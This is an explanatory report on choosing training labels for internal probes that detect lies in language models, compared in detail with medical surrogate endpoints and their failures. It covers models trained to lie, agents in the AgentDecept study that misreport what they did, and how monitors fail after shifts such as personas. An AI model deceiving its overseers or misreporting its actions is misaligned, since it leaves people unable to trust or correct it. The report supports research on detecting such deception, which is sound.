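# Choosing surrogate training targets for internal monitors of model truthfulness

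## What an internal monitor learns from, and what a surrogate endpoint is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Some of that text is false, sometimes because the model has the fact wrong and sometimes because something pushes it to mislead, so that it contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. An internal monitor is a detector that tries to flag false or dishonest output by reading the numbers inside the network, rather than relying only on the finished text. Such monitors are appealing because fluent right and wrong answers can look alike on the page.

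Developers train an internal monitor on labelled examples, so they have to decide what the labels record. A direct target is the outcome itself, such as whether the answer was wrong or the model lied. A surrogate target is something that usually goes along with the outcome, such as how uncertain the model was or whether the prompt told it to lie. The name comes from medicine, where researchers have long used stand-in measurements, called surrogate endpoints, in clinical trials and have argued about when to trust them.

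### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which its layers revise in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vectors at these intermediate steps are the model's activations. Lie-detection research commonly uses the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. This vector typically has thousands of numbers for each token, and each layer produces a new version of it.

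The usual instrument for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that takes a vector and returns a score. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer, because it takes a reading at one place without disturbing the model. With two classes the formula is

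p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w can be seen as a direction in activation space, and the score p depends only on how far along that direction the response lies.

Fitting a probe takes four steps. The developer collects responses and gives each a label y, say 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. The developer then runs the model over the responses and saves h at a chosen layer and token. Next, an optimiser adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Finally, the developer tests the probe on responses held back from the fitting. The language model stays frozen throughout. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the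 optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probe's good performance shows a correlation between the activations and the labelled property, but doesn't show that the model uses that property when it produces its answer. Belinkov also describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who assigned labels at random and refitted the probe. A probe that still does well has memorised examples. Linear probes tended to do much worse on random labels than on real ones, while more complex probes often did well on both, which is one argument for keeping the classifier simple.

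A correlation can be enough for a monitor if it holds up when conditions change, and the training data matter more here than the probe's formula. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight published probes for truth, lying and deception. All eight were linear, and they differed most in their training data. One probe learned from simple statements about cities and Spanish translations, each labeled true or false, which is a direct target for factual falsehood. Another learned from scientific facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and its labels recorded the instruction. All of the facts were true, so being told to be dishonest served as a surrogate for being dishonest. A third probe learned from a single pair of examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with yes and once with no.

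The developer also has to choose which layer and which tokens the monitor reads. Von Klinski and colleagues generally chose the earliest layer with the best validation score, which for most probes was in the middle of the network. Their new probe reads the token that marks the end of the model's turn, because that token is the same in every example and carries little meaning by itself. Other designs score every token in the response and take the average or the maximum.

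The fitting procedure doesn't tie w to truth specifically, because any property that separates the two groups of examples will lower the loss. Suppose every lie in the training set comes with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that orders the model to deceive, and no honest answer does. A probe can then score perfectly by detecting that instruction. A confounder is a property like this one, which correlates with the label in the training data and which the probe may learn instead of the property it was meant to detect.

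### Scoring a monitor

A hypothetical monitor scores ten answers, with a higher score marking an answer as more likely to be false. The five false answers get 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30. The five true answers get 0.85, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case, here a false answer, scores above a random negative one. Five false and five true answers make 25 pairs, and the false answer scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that true answers tend to score higher than false ones. One probe in the comparison by von Klinski and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.901 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a persona such as a flat-earther. Its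 AUROC fell to 0.328 when the researchers placed both kinds of answer under the persona's prompt.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, preferred AUROC to accuracy because AUROC needs no threshold. Their detectors were fine-tuned language models rather than probes, but the problem of transfer is the same. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out of it.

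An actual alarm does need a threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates at that threshold, the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives let through. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor above flags three of the five false answers and passes four of the five true ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 flags a fourth false answer and no more true ones, which raises balanced accuracy to 0.80 although the monitor itself has not changed. Averaging the two rates also prevents a detector from scoring well just because lies are rare. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that two earlier detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, about the same as chance, on models deliberately trained to lie.

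Operators who have to act on alarms usually care most about the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Avoiding any false alarms among the ten answers requires a threshold above 0.85, at which the monitor catches one of the five false answers. Allowing one false alarm among the five true answers lets it catch four. In real use, the false-alarm rate has to be low because most answers are honest, and a 1% rate on a million honest answers produces 10,000 alarms to check.

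A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still do badly here. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday chores in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and trained probes to detect reports that misstated what the agent had done. The probes read the activations of a second, open model as it processed the agents' transcripts. They detected outright false claims with an AUROC of 0.979.

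| False-alarm rate per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

Only 37 runs were deceptive, so 18.9% is seven runs, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The false-alarm rate is per turn, so the rate per run is higher. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, and if turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would set off at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

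Results of this type also depend on how researchers set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrated the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. A comparison between two training targets should therefore report both AUROC, which shows whether the scores rank responses better than chance, and the detection rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

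### Surrogate endpoints

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not, and its endpoints are the measurements that decide the comparison. *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers expect a surrogate endpoint to predict the benefit of a treatment, though it is not itself that benefit.

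The standard example is blood pressure. Patients want a blood-pressure drug to prevent strokes. Many trials, using a range of drugs, have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the first number in a reading) reduces the risk of stroke. A new trial can therefore measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

A rough calculation shows how much smaller a surrogate endpoint can make a trial. Suppose 1% of patients have a stroke each year, and a drug would cut that to 0.75%. By the usual sample-size formula, with 5% significance and 80% power, a one-year trial needs around 22,000 patients per group to detect the difference. Now suppose the same drug lowers systolic pressure by 5 points, and that pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15. A trial measuring blood pressure would need only about 140 patients per group. The stroke trial is so large because almost none of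 its patients have a stroke, and patients without one contribute very little information about the drug.

Surrogates also save time. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) gives the example of cancer, where showing that a drug prolongs life takes long follow-up, but researchers can measure a surrogate earlier or more often. Each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including lost sales under patent, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Sometimes a trial that waited for the clinical outcome would be unethical.

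Surrogate endpoints are common in drug trials. The FDA approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of one, according to its *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*. *A framework for the definition and interpretation* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of published trials that use them at 20% to 80%, depending on the definition. The range is wide partly because people disagree about whether to count measures that patients can feel but that also predict something worse later. Cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease, for example, matters in itself but also serves as a surrogate for disability and early death.

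Blood pressure is also a biomarker, a measured sign of some process in the body. Doctors use biomarkers for many purposes besides trials, such as diagnosing disease and identifying patients at risk. A biomarker can serve as a surrogate endpoint only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome, and medicine has formal criteria for judging whether it does. A measurement can predict very well who will fall ill and still be a poor guide to whether a drug works.

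### How the two fields correspond

The table matches the parts of a trial with the parts of a monitoring problem. This analogy is the report's own and does not come from either literature.

| In a clinical trial | In internal monitoring |
|---|---|
| Patient | One response by the model |
| Treatment, such as a blood-pressure drug | Shift: a change between training and use, such as a new task, prompt, persona or round of fine-tuning |
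| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Surrogate target, such as the model's uncertainty or an instruction to lie |
| Clinical outcome, such as stroke | Error or deception |

In the closest published work, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can release a change to an AI product on the strength of offline tests, without a live experiment on users. Each product change corresponds to a trial, and the offline test is the surrogate. In one example, a customer-support agent, the offline test judges whether a reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy, and the outcome is whether the customer's problem stays solved for seven days without a human stepping in. As with internal monitors, the surrogate must predict the effects of a change to an AI system, although here no monitor reads activations and nobody is choosing a training label.

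The treatment row fits least well, because doctors give a drug on purpose, hoping to improve the outcome, whereas a shift may be an accident or a side effect of training the model for something else. An AI researcher can also compare responses directly by putting the same question to the same model with and without the persona, as von Klinski and colleagues did, whereas a drug trial has to compare groups because a patient cannot both take the drug and not take it.

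Clinical surrogates and surrogate training targets differ mainly in when they replace the outcome. A clinical surrogate replaces it when a treatment is judged. If the trial measured only blood pressure, the regulator must decide without its data on strokes. A surrogate target replaces the outcome earlier, while the developer is fitting the predictor. The developer can still test the finished predictor on the outcome wherever outcome labels exist. For example, a developer can train a probe on instructions to lie and then measure its AUROC on actual lies told without such instructions. If the surrogate was a bad choice, the test may reveal this before anyone relies on the monitor.

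Some medical researchers do this in the opposite order. They train an AI model on untreated patients to predict a clinical outcome from a cheap measurement such as a heart trace, then use the model's predictions before and after treatment as a trial's endpoint. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that the properties that make a variable a good surrogate differ from those that make an AI model good at prediction. The warning also applies to monitors, because predicting lies well under training conditions does not establish how a probe will behave after a shift.

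This difference is reassuring only to the extent that outcome labels exist. Labels for factual errors are often easy to get, because somebody can look up the right answer. Labels for lies are harder to get, because they must also capture what the model takes to be true. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled their examples by comparing each model's answers with and without pressure, and about a quarter of the labels changed when a second model reviewed them with full information. The case that worries safety researchers most is a highly capable model with harmful aims of its own, and Cooney and colleagues point out that there are no real examples of it to label. A monitor for that case, much like a drug trial that measured only blood pressure, would rely on a surrogate without a direct check on the outcome.

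## The tests medicine applies before it accepts a surrogate

Statisticians have tried since the late 1980s to define when a surrogate endpoint can replace a clinical outcome. They developed most of their tests to fix problems with an earlier one, and no single test is conclusive. They did not design the tests for language models, so restating each one in monitoring terms is an extrapolation.

In the formulas, Z is the treatment (1 for treated patients, 0 for untreated), S is the surrogate, and T is the true outcome. For a monitor, Z is the shift, S is the surrogate target, and T is the error or lie.

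### The Prentice criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice published the first formal definition in 1989. S counts as a surrogate for T if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. In practice researchers check four conditions, which Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets out in terms of distributions, where f(T | Z) means the distribution of T given Z:

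- The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- The outcome is independent of the treatment given the surrogate: f(T | Z, S) = f(T | S).

The independence condition causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a change of diet prevents colorectal cancer partly by preventing polyps and partly in some other way. Two people with the same polyps would then have different risks of cancer depending on their diet, so polyps would fail as a surrogate. Researchers can't easily rule out a second route, because a trial may be too small to detect it. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, call the requirement essentially impossible to verify. They add that a surrogate that is excellent for one intervention might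 not work at all for another.

The conditions on the treatment's effects can also be hard to meet. Molenberghs gives the example of a 190-patient trial of interferon-alpha for macular degeneration, an eye disease, in which vision at six months was the candidate surrogate for vision at one year. The two measurements were closely related (p < 0.0001), but the treatment had no statistically significant effect on either (p = 0.13 at six months and 0.079 at one year). The trial therefore could not have established even a good surrogate.

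*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* notes that meeting the criteria doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with good outcomes but makes the outcome worse. For example, if very low blood pressure were as dangerous as high blood pressure, a drug could improve the average while lowering some patients' pressure too far.

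For a surrogate target, the independence condition means that once a developer knows the surrogate's value for a response, knowing whether the response came before or after the shift gives no further information about whether it is false. The model's uncertainty would fail this condition if, for example, 5% of its confident answers were wrong under the ordinary prompt and 40% were wrong under a persona.

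### The proportion explained

Few surrogates could be expected to carry the whole of a treatment's effect, so Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992 to measure how much of it they carry. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β,

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. A value of 1 would mean that the surrogate accounts for the entire effect, and 0 that it accounts for none.

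In the macular degeneration trial, β was 4.12 points on the vision scale and PE was 0.65, so about 1.4 points remained after adjustment. The 95% confidence interval for PE ran from −0.22 to 1.51, which includes both 0 (none of the effect) and 1 (all of it). Molenberghs also reports a PE of 1.34 for a surrogate in ovarian cancer, and an interval from −4.97 to 5.99 for one in colorectal cancer.

These absurd values follow from the algebra. In the simple linear model,

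PE = ρ × √(σ_TT / σ_SS) × α / β.

Here ρ is the correlation between S and T among patients on the same treatment, σ_TT and σ_SS are the variances of T and S, and α is the treatment's effect on S. The product can fall below 0 or above 1. Because β is in the denominator, it is also very unstable when the treatment's effect on the outcome is small or uncertain.

A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix a second problem. Le Coent and colleagues explain that adjusting for a surrogate measured after treatment can bias the estimate. If treated and untreated patients now have the same blood pressure, the treated ones would have had higher pressure without the drug, so they were probably sicker to begin with. Comparing the two groups mixes the drug's effect with that difference. Mediation analysis gives the proportion a clearer meaning by defining the effect that passes through the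 surrogate in explicitly causal terms, but it needs strong assumptions, and researchers have mostly applied it to one trial at a time.

In monitoring, the proportion would be the share of a shift's effect on the error rate that disappears after adjusting for the surrogate target. It would be unstable for any shift that barely changed the error rate.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

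A single trial supplies one treatment effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, which is a single point on a graph. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed using many trials instead. For patient j in trial i, they fit

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij.

The μ terms are the averages without treatment, α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects in trial i, and the ε terms are what is left over for each patient. Two separate measures come out of the model, given here in their simplest form:

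R²_indiv = corr(ε_S, ε_T)²

R²_trial = corr(α_i, β_i)².

Individual-level association means that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes than other patients on the same treatment in the same trial. Trial-level association means that the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. A surrogate can easily have one without the other. For example, patients with milder disease may have good test results and also live longer, whatever drug they take. This produces a strong individual-level association even if a drug that improves the test result has no effect on survival.

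The estimates are also far more stable than the proportion explained. In the macular degeneration trial, with each treatment centre analysed as a separate trial, R²_trial was 0.69 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.86) and R²_indiv was 0.48 (0.38 to 0.59).

Validating a surrogate takes data from many trials. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, puts the minimum at 10. The researchers had only two, so they grouped the hospitals by region into 28 units. That yields enough points for a graph, but units from the same trial all compare the same treatments, so they provide little evidence about a different drug. Webb and colleagues note that by the time researchers have run enough trials to validate a surrogate, they hardly need it any more. They also warn against expecting an R² close to 1 even from a perfect surrogate, because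 chance variation in each trial scatters the points.

A surrogate target has individual-level association if false answers score higher on it than true ones under fixed conditions. It has trial-level association if the shifts in conditions that raise its scores most also add the most errors or lies. An AUROC from one test set measures individual-level association, so a high value is not evidence of trial-level association.

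### The surrogate threshold effect

In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse suggested the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome. This is a more practical summary than R², because a doctor can't tell from an R² of 0.7 what to conclude from a new trial.

To find the threshold, researchers plot α_i against β_i for past trials, fit a line, and draw a band around it showing where a new trial's true effect should fall. The threshold is the point where the whole band lies on the side of benefit. Even with unlimited data, the band has some width because the variance of the prediction is then (1 − R²_trial) × Var(β_i).

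An invented example shows how much R²_trial matters. Suppose the outcome is survival and the effect is a hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the treated and control groups, with values below 1 favouring the treatment. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.3. If R²_trial is 0.95, a predicted hazard ratio below about 0.88 is enough to conclude that the treatment helps. If R²_trial is 0.71, the prediction has to be below about 0.73, a much larger benefit.

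*Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2024) describes a real case in which relapse-free survival was the surrogate for overall survival in melanoma. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.77 for relapse or death, and the drug under review passed comfortably with 0.57. The calculation assumes that the new treatment resembles the earlier ones. A drug that works by a new mechanism may lie far from the line, and the band does not account for that.

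In monitoring, the threshold would be how much the surrogate target must rise after a shift before a developer can conclude that errors or lies have become more common.

### Principal surrogacy and other causal definitions

Causal definitions compare what would happen to the same patient with and without treatment. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, S₁ with treatment and S₀ without it, and two potential outcomes, T₁ and T₀. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin used these to define a principal surrogate, which requires that the treatment have no average effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate it would leave unchanged (S₁ = S₀). In 2008 Gilbert and Hudgens added that the treatment must affect the outcome among patients whose surrogate it would change enough. Sorting patients by the pair (S₀, S₁) avoids the bias that affects the proportion explained, because the treatment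 a patient receives doesn't alter the pair.

The obstacle is that nobody ever sees both members of the pair. Molenberghs describes a related measure, the individual causal association, which shows how serious this is. It is the correlation between a patient's change in outcome, T₁ − T₀, and change in surrogate, S₁ − S₀. If the variances are the same with and without treatment, it equals

ρ_Δ = [ρ(T₀,S₀) + ρ(T₁,S₁) − ρ(T₁,S₀) − ρ(T₀,S₁)] / [2 √((1 − ρ(T₀,T₁)) (1 − ρ(S₀,S₁)))].

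A trial can estimate only ρ(T₀,S₀) and ρ(T₁,S₁), since the other four correlations each involve a treated and an untreated version of the same person. Suppose these two correlations are both 0.75, and that ρ(T₀,T₁) and ρ(S₀,S₁) are both 0.6. If the remaining two are both 0.5, ρ_Δ is 0.63 and the surrogate is fairly informative, but if they are both 0.7, ρ_Δ is 0.13 and the surrogate is nearly useless. The trial data would look the same in either case, so statisticians calculate ρ_Δ over a range of plausible values and report the spread.

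A surrogate target would meet the principal definition if a shift that left it unchanged on a question also left the average truthfulness of the answer unchanged, and a shift that moved it enough also changed the truthfulness. This test should be easier to run on a language model than on patients, because a researcher can put the same question to the model with and without a persona and observe both the surrogate and the truthfulness each time, averaging over repeated runs if the answers vary.

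### Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma

Treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow, has improved so much that trials have become very slow. According to FDA's draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), newly diagnosed patients are now expected to survive a median of 7 to 10 years. An older surrogate, the share of patients whose cancer responds to treatment, has lost much of its value because it now exceeds 90% in newly diagnosed patients. Researchers have turned to minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells that remain after treatment. A patient is negative if a test that can detect one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones finds none.

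In *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gathered 20 treatment comparisons from 19 randomised trials. For each comparison, they took the odds ratio for becoming negative for minimal residual disease and the hazard ratio for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer advances or the patient dies. Five of the comparisons follow as examples, with odds ratios calculated from the rounded percentages.

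| Trial | Negative: new treatment vs control | Odds ratio | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSTON | 5% vs 4% | 1.3 | 0.70 |
| TOURMALINE-MM3 | 26% vs 18% | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| PERSEUS | 75% vs 48% | 3.3 | 0.42 |
| MAIA | 31% vs 10% | 4.0 | 0.53 |
| CARTITUDE-4 | 61% vs 16% | 8.2 | 0.26 |

Treatments that cleared the marrow more often tended to delay progression more. Across all 20 comparisons, R²_trial was 0.71 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.89), below the 0.8 that Ren and colleagues had set for a strong surrogate. The individual-level association looked much stronger. Patients who became negative had about seven times the odds of staying alive and free of progression (odds ratio 7.28, 5.60 to 8.95). This figure comes from seven trials, and the team had to reconstruct the individual patient records from published survival curves.

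Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate for overall survival. With overall survival as the outcome, R²_trial fell to about 0.6. Among newly diagnosed patients fit for a transplant, it was only 0.13, although that estimate comes from five comparisons.

The FDA has published no minimum values for these statistics. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, describe the rules used by one of the research groups that brought the myeloma evidence to the agency. The group would call the surrogate fully validated only if the odds ratio was above 3, at least one of two estimates of R²_trial was above 0.8, neither estimate was below 0.7, and the lower confidence limit was above 0.6. A clear odds ratio above 3 was enough to call it "reasonably likely" to predict benefit.

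Ge and colleagues then applied the rules to simulated sets of trials in which they had fixed the true associations.

| True R²_trial | Passed as fully validated | Passed as reasonably likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3–6% | 99–100% |
| 0.65 | 23–26% | 97–100% |
| 0.95 | 49–75% | 97–100% |

The strict rule rejected many good surrogates and accepted some mediocre ones. The lenient rule accepted nearly everything, even when the true odds ratio was 1, meaning the surrogate had no association with the individual patient's outcome. The method greatly overestimated the odds ratio, perhaps because patients who survive longer have more opportunity to be counted as responders. That is a good reason to distrust the odds ratio of 7.28 and the corresponding 4.37 that Ge and colleagues found in 11 real trials. Their R²_trial from the same trials was 0.68, close to Ren and colleagues' estimate, but with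 an interval from 0.28 to 0.89.

In April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to accept residual disease as a surrogate for accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, but the company must then confirm the benefit or risk losing the approval. The draft guidance of January 2026 recommends that a randomised trial continue after the early analysis to measure progression and survival. This is a sensible use of a surrogate with moderate trial-level support, because later outcome data can overturn the decision. The guidance describes the data as insufficient for maintenance treatment. It also describes the relevance to CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's engineered immune cells, as unknown because the analyses before the committee included no trials of them.

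On 13 August 2026, the FDA (2026) approved the drug iberdomide on this basis. The patient organisation Blood Cancer United describes the approval as the first use of the new approach. In the trial, 41% of patients on the iberdomide combination had a complete response with no detectable residual disease, against 21% on an established combination. Shah, Miandad and colleagues (*Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, 2026) point out that a negative test for residual disease counted whenever it occurred, and that iberdomide continued until the disease progressed while one of the control drugs stopped after eight cycles. Patients on iberdomide therefore had longer to reach a negative result. Shah and colleagues doubt that this explains a gap of 20 percentage points, but there is still no proof that patients on iberdomide live longer.

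Iberdomide is approved for patients who have already had treatment, for whom the trial-level evidence is less settled. Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy*, analysed trials with 15,304 patients. Treatment effects on residual disease predicted effects on progression-free survival in newly diagnosed patients (slope −0.35, p < 0.001), but the relationship was weak and not significant in relapsed patients (slope −0.06, p = 0.635). Ren and colleagues found an R²_trial of 0.72 for relapsed patients, from seven comparisons. With so few trials, either result could be misleading.

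### How often anyone applies the tests

The surrogate validation in myeloma was unusually thorough. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service in England and Wales should fund. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz examined 47 cancer appraisals that NICE published between February 2022 and May 2023. Eighteen of the appraisals used surrogates, 37 in total.

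| Best evidence offered for the surrogate | Number of surrogates |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

The appraisals stated the strength of an association for only six of the 37 surrogates, and they quantified how an effect on the surrogate translates into an effect on the outcome for only two. NICE recommended the treatment in 17 of the 18 appraisals, twice through a special cancer fund. The surrogates may have influenced those decisions less than the counts suggest, since most companies based their economic models on early survival data from their own trials or on outside data.

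Standards also differ between countries. NICE sets no threshold, while its German counterpart, IQWiG, recommends that the lower confidence limit of the correlation exceed 0.85. Residual disease in myeloma would fall well short of that, because its lower limit of 0.52 for R²_trial corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72.

In the United States, the FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes the table for not indicating how strong the evidence is for any of them, and says that drug developers nonetheless treat it as a list of approved options. It cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival. Acceptance by a regulator or popularity among researchers is therefore weak evidence that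 a surrogate has passed any of these tests.

### Accurate AI predictions can be poor surrogates

*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* uses a simulation to show why accuracy is an unreliable way to judge an AI model that serves as a surrogate. The outcome depends on two hidden features of a patient's health, and the treatment raises only one of them. The AI model receives a reading of each feature, which may be clear or noisy, and is trained to predict the outcome using data from untreated patients only. The researchers then use its predictions to estimate the treatment's effect. The actual effect, calculated from their equations, is about 0.66.

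| Reading of the feature the treatment changes | Reading of the other feature | Model's R² on untreated patients | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Very noisy | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Very noisy | Clear | 0.51 | −0.53 |
| Slightly noisy | Clear | 0.81 | −0.22 |

Of two models with nearly the same accuracy, one estimated the treatment effect almost exactly and the other underestimated it by four-fifths. The most accurate of the three models underestimated it by a third. Both features contribute equally to accuracy on untreated patients, but the estimate of the effect depends on whether the model's inputs include the feature that the treatment changes.

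In a real example from the same study, the researchers trained a model to predict heart failure from electrocardiograms, leaving out patients who had received either of two breast cancer treatments known to damage the heart, anthracyclines and trastuzumab. The model had an AUROC of 0.847, but its predictions captured the harm from anthracyclines better than the harm from trastuzumab, a difference the AUROC did not show. Anthracyclines cause structural damage, while trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway, and the researchers suggest that the model picks up structural damage more readily. The assumption that a measurement captures a treatment's mechanism cannot be tested without outcomes from treated patients.

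A small number of those outcomes can greatly reduce the error. The researchers' correction starts from the average predicted effect, adds the model's average error on a few treated patients with known outcomes, and subtracts its average error on untreated ones. In the simulation, labels for 5% of the treated patients reduced the worst error in the table from −0.53 to 0.03. Using the predictions also made the corrected confidence interval about 30% narrower than one based on the labelled patients alone. With the most accurate of the three models, it was less than half as wide, so accuracy does help once there are labels to correct the bias.

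A probe trained before a shift and used after it has much the same problem as the electrocardiogram model. Its developer could check a sample of answers from after the shift and correct the estimate of how many were false. But the correction applies to averages, and according to the study, it cannot remove the bias from predictions for individual patients. A monitor has to judge individual answers, and the correction would not help it rank them any better.

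## How trusted surrogates have failed in medicine

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint concerns extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats, but they had no good evidence that this saved lives. When a large trial measured deaths, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

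### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart damaged by a heart attack often produces ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start too early in the lower chambers. Most cause no symptoms, but cardiologists worried that one could set off ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops the circulation. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, cite earlier evidence that survivors with more than 10 extra beats an hour had four times the mortality of other survivors. The beats also predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, as Maloney points out in the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), so they seemed to be more than a sign of a badly damaged heart.

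A pilot study of about 500 patients had shown that encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the beats. Earlier trials of such drugs had not shown that they reduced the long-term risk of sudden death, but doctors prescribed them anyway. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide for various heart-rhythm problems in April 1989. Maloney adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms.

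The US government-sponsored Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to settle the matter. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400 patients. They recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried the drugs openly while wearing a portable heart recorder. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, or whose short runs of fast beats fell by at least 90%, went on to the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

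The design favored the surrogate, since everyone who entered the main trial had already responded to a drug. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 (75%) responded, according to the CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). Of these responders, 1,455 entered the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo, and the other 272 entered the comparison of moricizine with placebo. The rules for stopping early also show that the investigators expected the drugs to help. They set a formal statistical boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm, according to DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*.

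In April 1989, after an average of 10 months of follow-up, the trial's safety board found that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), with about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Echt and colleagues later published the final figures, which include patients who enrolled after the board's data cut-off.

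| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

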